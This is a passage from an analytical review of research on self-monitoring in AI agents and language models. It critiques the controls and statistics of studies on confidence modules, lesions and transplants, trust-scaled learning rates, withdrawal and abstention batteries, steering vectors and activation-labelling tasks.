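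Another experiment tested the workspace in agents without a self-model. The agents saw two cues, one for colour and one for object type, and had to report both after a delay. They succeeded in 99.5 percent of episodes with all four workspace slots, 28.1 percent with two, and none with the workspace off.

Performance was bound to collapse here too, because Phua had routed the cues only through the workspace. For comparison, Phua also tested agents without a workspace, which performed near chance for the same reason.

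The drop with two slots is more informative, but its cause is unclear. Phua compares it to the limits of human memory, although two slots should in principle be enough for two cues. Phua removed the slots after training, so the policy received zeros where it had received information during training. In a smaller test with five agents, a decoder recovered stimulus information from the agents' internal activity about equally well at every capacity above zero. The policy may therefore have failed to use information that was still available. Training new agents with two slots from the start would show whether storage was the problem.

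### Noise in the workspace

Phua also used the two-cue task to test whether a self-model makes an agent more robust. After an agent stored information in its workspace, Phua added random noise to the slots before the policy read them. The slots' activity had a standard deviation of about 1, so noise of 0.04 was about 4 percent of the usual variation.

The workspace-only agent's accuracy fell from 100 to 75 percent at noise of about 0.04 and was near chance by 0.10. Two standard methods for making networks more robust did not help, even though one of them added workspace noise during training. The agent with a self-model stayed above 80 percent accuracy at noise of 0.50, the highest level tested.

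Active monitoring was not necessary for the agent's robustness to noise. In the standard version of this agent, the policy reads the self-model's compressed summary instead of the workspace, which could filter out noise. But Phua ran a control in which the self-model was off and the policy read the noisy workspace directly. This agent also stayed above 75 percent accuracy at noise of 0.50.

Training may have caused the difference, because learning to predict whether their decisions were correct could have changed how the self-model agents stored the cues. Suppose one agent stores two cues as patterns that are 0.1 apart, and another stores them 2 apart. Noise of 0.5 would often make the first agent confuse the cues, but would rarely make the second agent do so. The second agent would keep this advantage even if an engineer removed its self-model.

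To test this, an experimenter could train the same network without the confidence target, or with the correct and incorrect targets shuffled. If the agents were still robust, learning to monitor could not be the reason. Phua did test whether compression alone was enough by replacing the self-model with an ordinary network that reduced the workspace to 64 numbers. That agent fell to 75 percent accuracy at noise of only 0.023.

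The compression test was a pilot with five seeds, and the self-model agents performed less consistently than the main result suggests. Three of the five stayed above 75 percent accuracy throughout, while the other two fell to that level when noise reached about 0.17. Those two were still much more robust than the workspace-only agents.

Phua cautions against attributing the robustness only to the self-model's compression, but also suggests that a workspace needs a self-model for "quality control". The control with the self-model turned off does not support that stronger claim. Robustness to workspace noise did not mean robustness in general. The study's agents that scored higher on a combination of measures that included type-2 AUROC tended to lose more accuracy when task conditions changed.

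Phua presents the study as a proof of concept. Twenty seeds are enough to show very large effects, but not to estimate moderate ones precisely. The agents learned by imitation in simple gridworlds, with direct training on whether their decisions were correct. Phua leaves open whether reward alone could produce similar confidence, and whether the results would hold in language models or in environments where noise builds up over longer periods.

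### A lesion that the wiring would not decide

An experimenter could answer the wiring objection by giving both the policy and the confidence output access to the self-model, the workspace and the recurrent memory. Training would then determine which of these each output used. If removing the self-model still reduced metacognitive sensitivity but not accuracy, the agent would have learned to separate the two functions.

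*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports learned separation of this kind between other abilities. The researchers studied six language models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1 percent of neurons and replaced their activity with activity from an altered version of the problem. This reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent in different domains. Replacing the activity with zeros or averages gave similar results. The same method could test whether reporting confidence relies on its own neurons.

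In the redesigned version of Phua's experiment, the replacement values for the self-model should come from other trials with equally noisy cues. Otherwise, the lesion might only remove information about how noisy the cue was, which an observer could also use to predict errors. The experimenter should vary the strength of the lesion and compare it with a sham lesion, which follows the same procedure without disabling anything, as Sanyal did. Removing the same number of units elsewhere would help check whether the effect was specific to the self-model.

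Even a well-controlled lesion shows only that a component matters, not what it computes. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, address this with transplants. They trained small language models in which one module might have information about who is holding a football while another has information about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the second module could look up the holder's location or pass on an answer worked out by the first. Cutting the connection between them would cause an error either way.

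Suppose Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. The experimenter replaces the first module's message with one from another example, in which Bill has the football in the kitchen. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer is still "room". If it copies a finished answer from the message, it gives "kitchen". If it uses the message to look up Bill in its own memory, it gives "hospital".

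He and Wu compared two models with the same architecture but different training data. Both answered nearly every question correctly, but failed when the connection was cut. After a transplant from another example, one model passed on that example's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other model looked up the new holder in its own memory in all 512.

Transplants can also reveal a component's role when a lesion has little effect. In two models with a backup route between modules, zeroing the main route reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Transplanting a message through the main route changed 76 and 134 answers to the location of the new holder, while matched random noise changed only 3 and 2 answers in this way.

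An experimenter could do the same with Phua's self-model by recording its activity on a trial the agent got wrong and inserting that activity into a trial the agent got right. If the agent's confidence fell to its level on the trial it got wrong, the confidence output would depend on the self-model. If confidence stayed the same, the agent might have learned to ignore the self-model, as Xie's agent did with its monitoring signals.

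Removing the monitor will affect accuracy only if the agent uses its confidence to decide what to do. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes several language-model agents that assess their own ability and can pass tasks to one another. Replacing their self-assessments with a fixed confidence reduced accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, to 75.6 percent. A fixed confidence may also change how often the agents pass on tasks. Shuffling the original assessments among tasks would keep the same confidence values and test whether it matters which task each assessment belongs to.

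## Does adding a monitor make an agent perform better?

Lesioning a trained agent shows what that agent relies on, but not whether an agent trained without the component would have done worse. An engineer deciding whether to give the foraging robot a monitor therefore has to train agents with and without one and compare their performance. Showing that the monitor is accurate isn't enough, because Phua's lesion destroyed an agent's metacognitive sensitivity but left its task accuracy unchanged.

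### Xie's survival test

Xie ran this comparison on the agent described earlier, which moves around a ring looking for food and avoiding predators. Two of its three self-monitoring modules produce the confidence output, the surprise signal, the five-step forecast, and weights that divide attention among the network's layers. The third estimates a "felt duration" and uses it to adjust how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

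The score is the amount of food eaten divided by the number of deaths over the whole training run, so both fast learning and final skill raise it. Xie trained each version with 20 random seeds, on a stable ring and on one whose conditions changed over time.

An agent with modules could do better for reasons unrelated to monitoring. The modules add weights, so Xie included a parameter-matched control agent with no modules but 40 units per layer instead of 32. The modules also add training, because their prediction errors adjust layers they share with the policy. To control for this, Xie trained another version on random targets, which put similar pressure on the shared layers but carry no information about the agent.

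Earlier work shows that the random targets are necessary because an agent may benefit from predicting almost anything, including itself. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) had agents predict the future totals of random signals as a side task, and found this promising in games where rewards are rare. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) found that most side tasks it tried improved on the baseline, even those that involved predicting what would happen if the agent moved at random.

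These are the average food-to-death ratios:

| Version | Stable, 10,000 steps | Stable, 50,000 steps | Changing, 10,000 steps | Changing, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Integrated modules | Not run | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| No modules | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Larger network, no modules | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Random targets | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

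The add-on modules brought no significant benefit in any of the four conditions. On the stable ring at 10,000 steps, the versions' averages differed by at most 0.12, while the standard deviation across runs of each version was at least 0.22.

This null result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. With 20 runs per version, an experimenter has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

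Xie also tested the add-on modules in a two-dimensional world where the agent could see only part of its surroundings, which might make monitoring more useful. The agent with the modules scored 0.041, and the agent without them scored 0.057. If Xie again used 20 seeds per version, the gap is about three standard errors based on the published figures, so the modules may have hurt performance. But the low scores show that both agents had barely learned to survive, and Xie did not test the integrated version in this world.

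### Why the modules had no effect

In the run that Xie examined most closely, the confidence output averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of only 0.002. The standard deviation did not exceed 0.0051 in any run. The attention weights also barely changed, even around deaths. Felt duration varied from 0.73 to 0.91, but this moved the discount factor only from 0.99009 to 0.99027. A reward 100 steps away therefore always counted for 37 to 38 percent of its full value.

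A signal that hardly varies could still matter if the policy were extremely sensitive to it. Xie checked this with a policy-sensitivity analysis, which changes one signal, holds everything else fixed and compares the action probabilities before and after. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

Here p(a) is the original probability of action a, q(a) is its probability after the change, and the sum is over all actions. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If a policy's probabilities for its two actions change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.02.

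Xie changed the confidence signal by 0.5, about 200 times its typical standard deviation. The agent's action probabilities diverged from their original values by less than 0.00001 on average. With two possible actions, shifting the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.502 produces a divergence of 0.000008. Confidence may have mattered on a few steps, but not many, because a divergence of 0.02 on one step in a thousand would have raised the average to 0.00002.

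Xie attributes the failure to redundancy. The modules compute their signals from the layers' activity, which comes from observations that the policy already receives. On a ring that the agent can see in full, the signals are a delayed and degraded copy of information it already has. The policy didn't use them because training never required it to. The modules' own prediction errors still fell during training, so an engineer who watched only those errors would have thought the monitor was working.

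Because the confidence signal was almost constant, the policy had nothing to learn from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the policy would have used a confidence signal that varied with the agent's mistakes.

### Moving the signals onto the decision path

In Xie's redesign, confidence scales the incentive to explore, surprise triggers communication between layers, and the five-step forecast goes directly into the policy. On the changing ring at 50,000 steps, this integrated version scored 1.08 and the add-on version scored 0.90.

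The difference is 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). The p-value is 0.06, meaning that if the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 percent of the time. The integrated version did better on 13 of the 20 seeds. If each version were equally likely to do better on any given seed, the integrated version would do better on 13 or more of them about 13 percent of the time.

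Even if a larger experiment confirmed the gap between the redesign and the add-on version, it would show only that one way of attaching the modules is better than another. The add-on version scored lower than the agent with no modules (0.90 against 1.03), although that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.14). If the pressure toward predictability noted earlier lowered the score, a redesign that only removed this harm would score higher than the add-on version without improving on the agent with no modules.

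The integrated version's advantage over no monitoring, the comparison that matters here, was 0.05 (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.16 to a gain of about 0.26.

Added capacity is another possible explanation. The five-step forecast doubles the number of inputs to the policy, the part of the network that chooses actions. When Xie tested the three pathways separately, the forecast scored 1.04, confidence 0.96 and surprise 0.94. The pathway that enlarged the policy's input scored highest, but the differences were well within chance. Xie recommends, but did not run, a control that replaces the forecast with random numbers, which would separate the effect of the forecast's content from the effect of added capacity.

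The larger network without modules had the highest average, 1.18. It did not significantly outperform the integrated version (p = 0.40), but its lead over the add-on version was 2.8 standard errors by the published figures. This is stronger evidence than Xie has for any benefit of the redesign.

Xie sensibly concludes that self-monitoring should be part of the agent's decision process rather than an add-on. This ensures that the monitor's signal affects decisions, but not that the signal is informative. If confidence stayed near 0.47, as it did in the add-on version, the redesign would always multiply the incentive to explore by about 1.03, and an engineer could replace the monitor with that constant.

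### An agent that slows its own learning

A monitor can also track how training is going. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a trust signal between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly each round of experience changes the policy.

The signal comes from the agent's reward prediction errors. After each round, a controller computes the variance of the recent errors and compares it with a running average. Trust rises by a small step if the variance is below the average and falls by a larger step otherwise. Trust then scales the learning rate. While trust is below a threshold, a fail-safe keeps the controller from raising the learning rate above its normal value, but does not itself stop learning.

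Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On about half of the steps, they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the reward. This noise averages zero, so it makes the best policy harder to find without changing which policy is best. Every version of the agent used PPO and gave less weight to unreliable samples. The comparison agents included plain PPO and PPO with a learning rate that either fell on a fixed schedule or adapted to recent gradients, the adjustments that training computes for the network's weights. In another version, trust could fall but never recover. Each agent trained for 120,000 steps with five seeds.

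The full trust agent reached an average final return of 61.59, compared with 29.50 for a baseline. It failed late in training in one of five runs, while the baseline did so in two of five, a difference of only one run. In a separate comparison under constant noise, the agent without the monitor had a higher return than the agent with it, 127.41 against 88.52.

The trust rule may explain that reversal. Suppose trust rises by 0.01 after a good round and falls by 0.05 after a bad one. Trust then grows only if more than five rounds in six are good. Under constant noise, the variance fluctuates around a steady level and may be below its average only about half the time. Trust would sink to the bottom of its range even though nothing was getting worse, and the agent would learn more slowly than it should.

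Zhang and colleagues describe the variance as an entirely internal signal, but a reward prediction error includes the reward, so noise in the reward directly raises the variance. The controller cannot distinguish errors caused by unstable learning, which slowing down might correct, from errors caused by the environment. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* illustrates this problem with a tennis player who keeps serving faults. More practice will help if the cause is poor technique, but not if it is the wind.

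The controller adds a few numbers and no network, so extra capacity is not a concern here. It does vary the learning rate, which makes the scheduled and adaptive versions useful controls. A stricter control would record the learning rates from one run of the trust agent and replay them in another run. The second agent would slow its learning just as often, but at moments unrelated to its own errors. If it did equally well, the monitoring would not have caused the benefit.

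Zhang and colleagues also tested recovery by disrupting the training of 23 saved agents, randomly flipping estimates of whether an action had turned out better or worse than expected. A controller cut the learning rate by 15 percent whenever an agent's return dropped sharply. Agents with the controller finished with a higher return than plain PPO in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. If each case were a coin toss, 13 or more would favour the controller about a third of the time. The controller did best after moderate collapses, improving recovery in 6 of 8 cases.

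The controller in this recovery test responds to the return, which an outside observer could also see. A larger benefit would show that slowing down after a period of low returns is useful, but it would not show that the agent gains from a signal about its own processing.

### Second networks in video games

Vargas Mazuera's thesis reports benefits from the wagering network in MAPS, described earlier. The thesis combines the wagering network with a "cascade", in which the main network processes each input 50 times. Each pass mixes 2 percent new activity with 98 percent old.

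Vargas Mazuera tested the two components separately and together in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. The baseline was a DQN, a standard agent that learns a value for each action. Each version trained for a million steps with three seeds. The table gives their average validation rewards and those of a standard actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together.

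| Game | Baseline | Second network only | Cascade only | Both | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 3.06 | 0.63 |
| Asterix | 2.49 | 5.48 | 1.59 | 4.54 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | 6.10 | 6.22 | 6.84 | 8.07 | 11.67 |
| Space Invaders | 19.71 | 20.95 | 29.62 | 26.80 | 59.26 |
| Freeway | 29.03 | 25.00 | 32.57 | 34.20 | 0.17 |

The thesis reports the second network's gain in Asterix as significant, with a t-score of 2.22. The cut-off appears to be about 1.96, since a score of 2.07 is treated as significant and one of 1.94 is not. That suits large samples, but with three runs per version the usual cut-off is 2.78. By that standard, the second network alone did not significantly improve on the baseline in any of the five games.

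The combination did pass the stricter cut-off in Seaquest, Breakout and Space Invaders. Comparing the combination with the cascade alone shows what the second network contributed. In Space Invaders, the cascade did better by itself. In Seaquest, where the player has to manage oxygen, avoid enemies and rescue divers, the combination scored 3.06 and the cascade alone 0.76. This is the best evidence in the thesis that the second network can help, although only when combined with the cascade.

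Results were similarly mixed in four games from Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of multi-agent environments, after 300,000 training steps with three seeds. In one harvesting game, the second network and the cascade together raised the reward from 29.21 to 34.52, while the cascade alone lowered it to 27.15. In another, the combination raised the reward from 19.52 to 25.21, but the cascade alone raised it to 26.05. In a game about claiming territory, the reward fell from 57.94 to 48.47. The second network alone made no significant difference in any of the four games. Vargas Mazuera calls these results preliminary.

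The second network added only 1.55 percent more parameters in MinAtar and 2.17 percent in Melting Pot, so the added size probably doesn't explain the gains. Computation differed more, since training the combination took about ten times as long as the baseline in MinAtar and four times as long in Melting Pot, mostly because of the repeated passes. The cascade-only version controls for most of this extra computation.

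The MinAtar results have a further problem, because under the published equations fifty passes should give the same result as one. The first pass sets the main network's hidden activity to its full value, and each later pass mixes that activity with an identical copy, since the input has not changed. Unless the code differs from the equations, or something random varies between passes, the cascade cannot explain the rise from 19.71 to 29.62 in Space Invaders.

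The second network can help only during training, when its errors adjust the main network, because the agent computes the value of each action from the main network's activity alone. Its benefit in Seaquest might therefore come from the content of the wagers or from having any side task. The thesis has no random-target control to distinguish these explanations. Shuffling the wager targets among time steps would provide one while keeping the same proportion of high and low wagers.

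The choice of learning method also mattered more than the monitor in some games. The actor-critic agent earned more than twice as much as the combination in Space Invaders and about 45 percent more in Breakout. The thesis still calls the combination superior in all five games because it ranks agents by t-score. This score divides each agent's gain over the baseline by the variation between runs, so a large but variable gain can rank below a small, consistent one.

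### When a monitor could help

The benefit an agent can get from a monitor's signal is the difference between the best it can do with the signal and the best it can do without it:

gain = E[max U(a | x, m)] − E[max U(a | x)]

Here x is the information the policy already has, m is the monitor's signal, and U is the expected reward for action a given that information. The maximum is over the available actions, and E is the average over situations.

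Suppose the foraging robot earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for passing. Its photographs all look equally clear, and it labels 70 percent of them correctly. Labelling everything would earn 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2 points per photograph, so without a monitor the robot should always pass and earn nothing. Suppose a monitor then assigns high confidence to half of the labels, of which 90 percent are correct, and low confidence to the other half, of which 50 percent are correct. If the robot labels only when confidence is high, it earns an average of 0.6 points on half of the photographs and 0 on the rest, or 0.3 per photograph overall.

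The gain disappears if any of three conditions fails:

- **The signal must add information.** If the photographs in the low-confidence half were visibly blurred, the policy could pass on those by itself and earn the same 0.3.
- **Action must depend on the signal.** If the confidence goes only to a screen in the office, the robot will still pass on everything.
- **A useful alternative must exist.** If the robot is not allowed to pass and has no better label to offer, it earns −0.2 however well it knows which labels are wrong.

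The monitor's benefits also have to outweigh its drawbacks, which include the computation it uses and any damage its training does to the layers it shares with the policy. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* suggests a way for the agent to account for these drawbacks in its own decisions. Each reading is treated as an action that updates a controller's beliefs about the system it controls, so the value-of-computation rule applies to monitoring too.

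Xie's add-on modules failed the first two conditions. The redesign enforced the second, but there is no sign that it met the first. In Vargas Mazuera's agents, the wager does not affect the choice of action, so any benefit must come through learning. Zhang and colleagues' trust signal seems more likely to meet all three conditions. A policy that sees only the runner's current position and speed cannot compute the variance of recent prediction errors, and slowing down is sometimes the right response. But the same reading can require opposite responses, depending on where the errors come from.

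The first condition seems hard to meet for any monitor that computes its signal from activity the policy can also read. Such a monitor can still help if the policy would have trouble extracting the information itself. For example, a confidence output trained on a record of right and wrong labels learns from information that the agent might pick up only slowly from reward alone. A monitor can also help if the agent's processing is noisy, because the input then doesn't determine whether a particular decision will be right. A fairer test than Xie's ring would give the agent noisy vision and let it look again for a small penalty, then compare a working monitor with one whose signals the experimenter had shuffled between trials.

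## Can language models read and use their own internal states?

Phua and Xie built monitors into their agents, so they knew which signal to examine and which part to remove. An ordinary language model has no part designed to monitor it. Its layers pass lists of numbers, called activations, from one to the next, and training adjusts the layers to predict text and follow instructions. Any ability to monitor itself would have to develop as a by-product of that training. Researchers look for this ability in what the model writes, how it behaves, and how both change when they alter its activations.

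### Why a model's account of itself is weak evidence

The simplest method is to ask the model, but it can describe its own processing convincingly without having any information about it, because its training text contains many human descriptions of doubting, remembering and calculating. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples from earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down, it described steps that matched what researchers found in its activations. When it added 36 and 59, its activations included a mechanism for sums near 92, but the model described steps it had not used. A reader could not tell from the descriptions alone which one was accurate.

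A model can also report correctly on itself without reading its internal states. In one study, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up by Song and colleagues, who found that the reports depended on the sentence's style. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and after a "factual" one it generally reported a low temperature. A different model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well.

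Aoki and colleagues therefore want tests that require privileged access. A model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and an observer cannot reliably work it out from the model's input and output text alone. This definition applies Hampton's distinction between private and public information to text.

By this standard, a self-report alone is the weakest evidence of self-monitoring. Behaviour that depends on confidence, such as declining to answer, is stronger evidence because the confidence signal has to affect more than the model's description of itself. The strongest evidence is a report that changes when researchers alter an internal state but not the text, since an observer reading the text would see no difference.

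### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In a single-author preprint, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The battery has 524 items in six tasks covering learning, calibration, social reasoning, attention, executive function (such as switching between tasks) and asking for help. He registered his plans for the first five tasks before collecting data, and added the help-seeking task later as an exploratory extension.

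After each answer in the first five tasks, he asked the model whether it wanted to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet on it. His main score is:

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | incorrect) − P(withdraw | correct)

A model that withdraws 40 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its correct ones has a withdraw delta of 35 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta, 39.4 points, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.70 by the same conversion as for high-or-low bets.

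Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 points. Five others, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept nearly every answer whether or not it was right. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers, even on tasks where it got everything right. Cacioli suggests that R1's long written reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw answers by default, but Qwen 80B Think also reasons at length and kept almost all of its answers. Moving the cut-offs that Cacioli used to group the models by five points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20.

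Cacioli reports that the models' ranks for accuracy and monitoring were largely inverted. He left R1 out of both rankings. These are some of the others:

| Model | Accuracy rank | Monitoring rank | Average withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
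| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

"Largely inverted" overstates the relationship between accuracy and monitoring. A rank correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inversion, and 0 would mean no relationship. Cacioli lists both ranks for 12 of the 19 models, and the correlation across all 19 must be between about −0.27 and 0.04, whatever the order of the other seven. Accuracy is a poor guide to monitoring in these results, but the less accurate models were not consistently better at monitoring.

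Some of the scores also depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93.0 points on the executive-function task, where it got 86 of 88 items right. That figure is consistent with the model withdrawing both errors and 6 of its correct answers. If it had kept one of the two errors, its delta would have been 50 points lower, and its monitoring rank would have dropped from first to fourth, assuming the average weights all five tasks equally.

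An accurate model can also score poorly on monitoring because the few items it misses mislead nearly every model. The learning task includes six trick items that 17 of the 20 models got wrong every time, while keeping and betting on every answer. GLM-5 made only six errors on this task, and the published scores imply that they were these six, so it could not have earned a positive delta there.

The models that did withdraw errors selectively may have been checking their answers rather than monitoring the process that produced them. When Cacioli asked a model whether to keep an answer, the model could see both the question and the answer, so it could have worked through the problem again. Another model could do the same, so the battery needs a control in which a second model decides which of the same answers to withdraw.

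In the exploratory task, the models first chose whether to answer directly, take a hint, or decline. A correct direct answer earned full credit, a correct answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6 percent of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But under this scoring, a direct answer was the better choice whenever the model had more than a 50 percent chance of being right. It scored 0.91 on the task, so it probably had little reason to ask for a hint.

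### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The battery's withdrawals had no consequences, and Cacioli did not alter the models' confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Google DeepMind researchers went further. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 trivia questions with four options each. At first, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match that model's accuracy on other questions, and separately asked the models to rate their confidence in words. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

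GPT-4o was right on 63.7 percent of questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6 percent and was right on 69.1 percent of the questions it answered. The earlier confidence values predicted when it would abstain. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia, or the question's wording.

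GPT-4o could have used its confidence much better to decide when to abstain. On a separate set of questions, its confidence separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence values for correct and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, abstaining on the 56.6 percent of questions with the lowest confidence would have raised its accuracy on the rest from 69.1 percent to about 94 percent.

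Choosing option 5 may have meant "none of these" instead of "I don't know". The researchers told the models that some questions might have no correct answer and to choose option 5 if they saw no clearly correct one, although every question had a correct answer. The choice could also result from what Hampton calls response competition, in which option 5 wins whenever the other four are weak.

To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where its best answer had a large lead over the abstention option, then subtracted the average for 25 questions where the lead was small. The difference is a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the activations to raise the model's confidence or subtract to lower it. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the vector would not simply separate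 right answers from wrong ones.

Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2 percent of 500 new questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised abstention to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent, averaged over the middle layers where steering worked best. The text of the questions was the same throughout.

The main doubt is whether the vector represents confidence. The researchers built it from the lead of the best answer over abstaining, when abstaining was available as option 5, because they wanted it to reflect confidence as the model uses it when choosing. It may therefore partly encode a tendency to choose option 5. They attribute 67.1 percent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, but confidence in abstaining is the probability the model gives to option 5, which is nearly the same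 as the behaviour they were trying to explain. A vector built from the first phase, when the model could not abstain, would better test whether general confidence drives the choice.

Steering also shows that a signal can control behaviour without being very accurate. Gemma was right on 59.2 percent of the questions it answered when it answered only 33.5 percent of them, compared with 53.7 percent when it answered 93 percent. Abstaining on most questions therefore removed only slightly more errors than abstaining at random would have, which fits the AUROC of 0.62 for this model's confidence.

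In the last phase, the researchers tried a prompted monitoring scheme, in which the instructions themselves tell a model to monitor its confidence. The model had to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, then answer only if the estimate exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction literally. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was:

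threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

On a scale of 0 to 100 for both confidence and threshold, a confidence of 80 gives a threshold of about 46, but a model following the instruction exactly would have a threshold of 80. GPT-4o was therefore far more cautious than the instruction required, though its confidence still strongly affected its choices.

Prompted monitoring also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5 percent of the time at most thresholds. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100. This let them study abstention, but it doesn't show how often Gemma would abstain with an ordinary prompt.

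The ratings in words predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for probability-based confidence, although the ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the models combine a signal from choosing an answer with a partly separate evaluation of it. However, two noisy measurements of a single signal would also each improve the prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't settle the question.

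### Learning to label activations

In human neurofeedback, a person watches a score computed from their brain activity and learns to change it. Li and colleagues adapted the method to language models and included a task that tests only reporting. They showed a model a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1 derived from the model's activations. The instructions described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain" but did not explain how to calculate it. The model then had to label a new sentence.

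To compute a label, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the tokens in the sentence, then measure how far this average, h, extends in a chosen direction, w:

a = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The label is 1 if a is at least its median across the sentences, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the average activations are (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), then a is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the median is 2, the label is 1. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, so there are many possible directions.

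Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples. It learned fastest when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. Among the other directions, it did better on those where activations varied most across sentences. It always did worse than an ideal observer, a simple classifier with direct access to all the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions a model can report form a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than its activations. Their estimate of 32 to 128 dimensions comes from a separate task in which models tried to change their activations.

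The main alternative explanation is that the model learned the labels from the text. If most of the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, the model can label the next sentence by its content, without reading its own activations. Aoki and colleagues raised this objection to the task in which the model changes its activations, but it also applies to the task in which the model reports them. Learning from the text would also explain why the metacognitive space is small, because directions with a clear meaning or a large spread are probably the easiest to infer from text. Li and colleagues accept that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. They present it as a way to specify exactly which internal activity a model has to report.

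Comparing models could distinguish the two explanations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for the task of changing activations, using newer open-weight models. Some models could write sentences that changed a score based on their own activations, but other models of similar ability changed the same scores by about as much. The same design could be used for the reporting task. If a second model learned to predict the first model's labels equally well, predicting them would not require privileged access.

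A model's activations can also hold information that never appears in its output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), cited by Baldelli and colleagues, asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage and found the correct number in its activations. This result does not by itself show that the model could report the number.

### Changing the state without changing the text

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, combined labelled examples with a direct change to the model's activations. They started from a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires an agent to act on beliefs and update them through metacognitive monitoring. They say they are not evaluating whether language models are conscious.

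The researchers first needed to measure how strongly a model represents each of two competing answers. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. As the model reasons, they copy its activations at one layer and one token. They insert the copy into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue the text. If the continuation mentions Paris, they count Paris as present in the copied activations.

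The dominance of an answer is the share of layer-token pairs at which it is present. Suppose researchers copy activations from 20 layers at each of 10 tokens, and find Paris in 90 of the 200 copies and New York in 20. Paris then has a dominance of 0.45 and New York has 0.10, a difference of 0.35.

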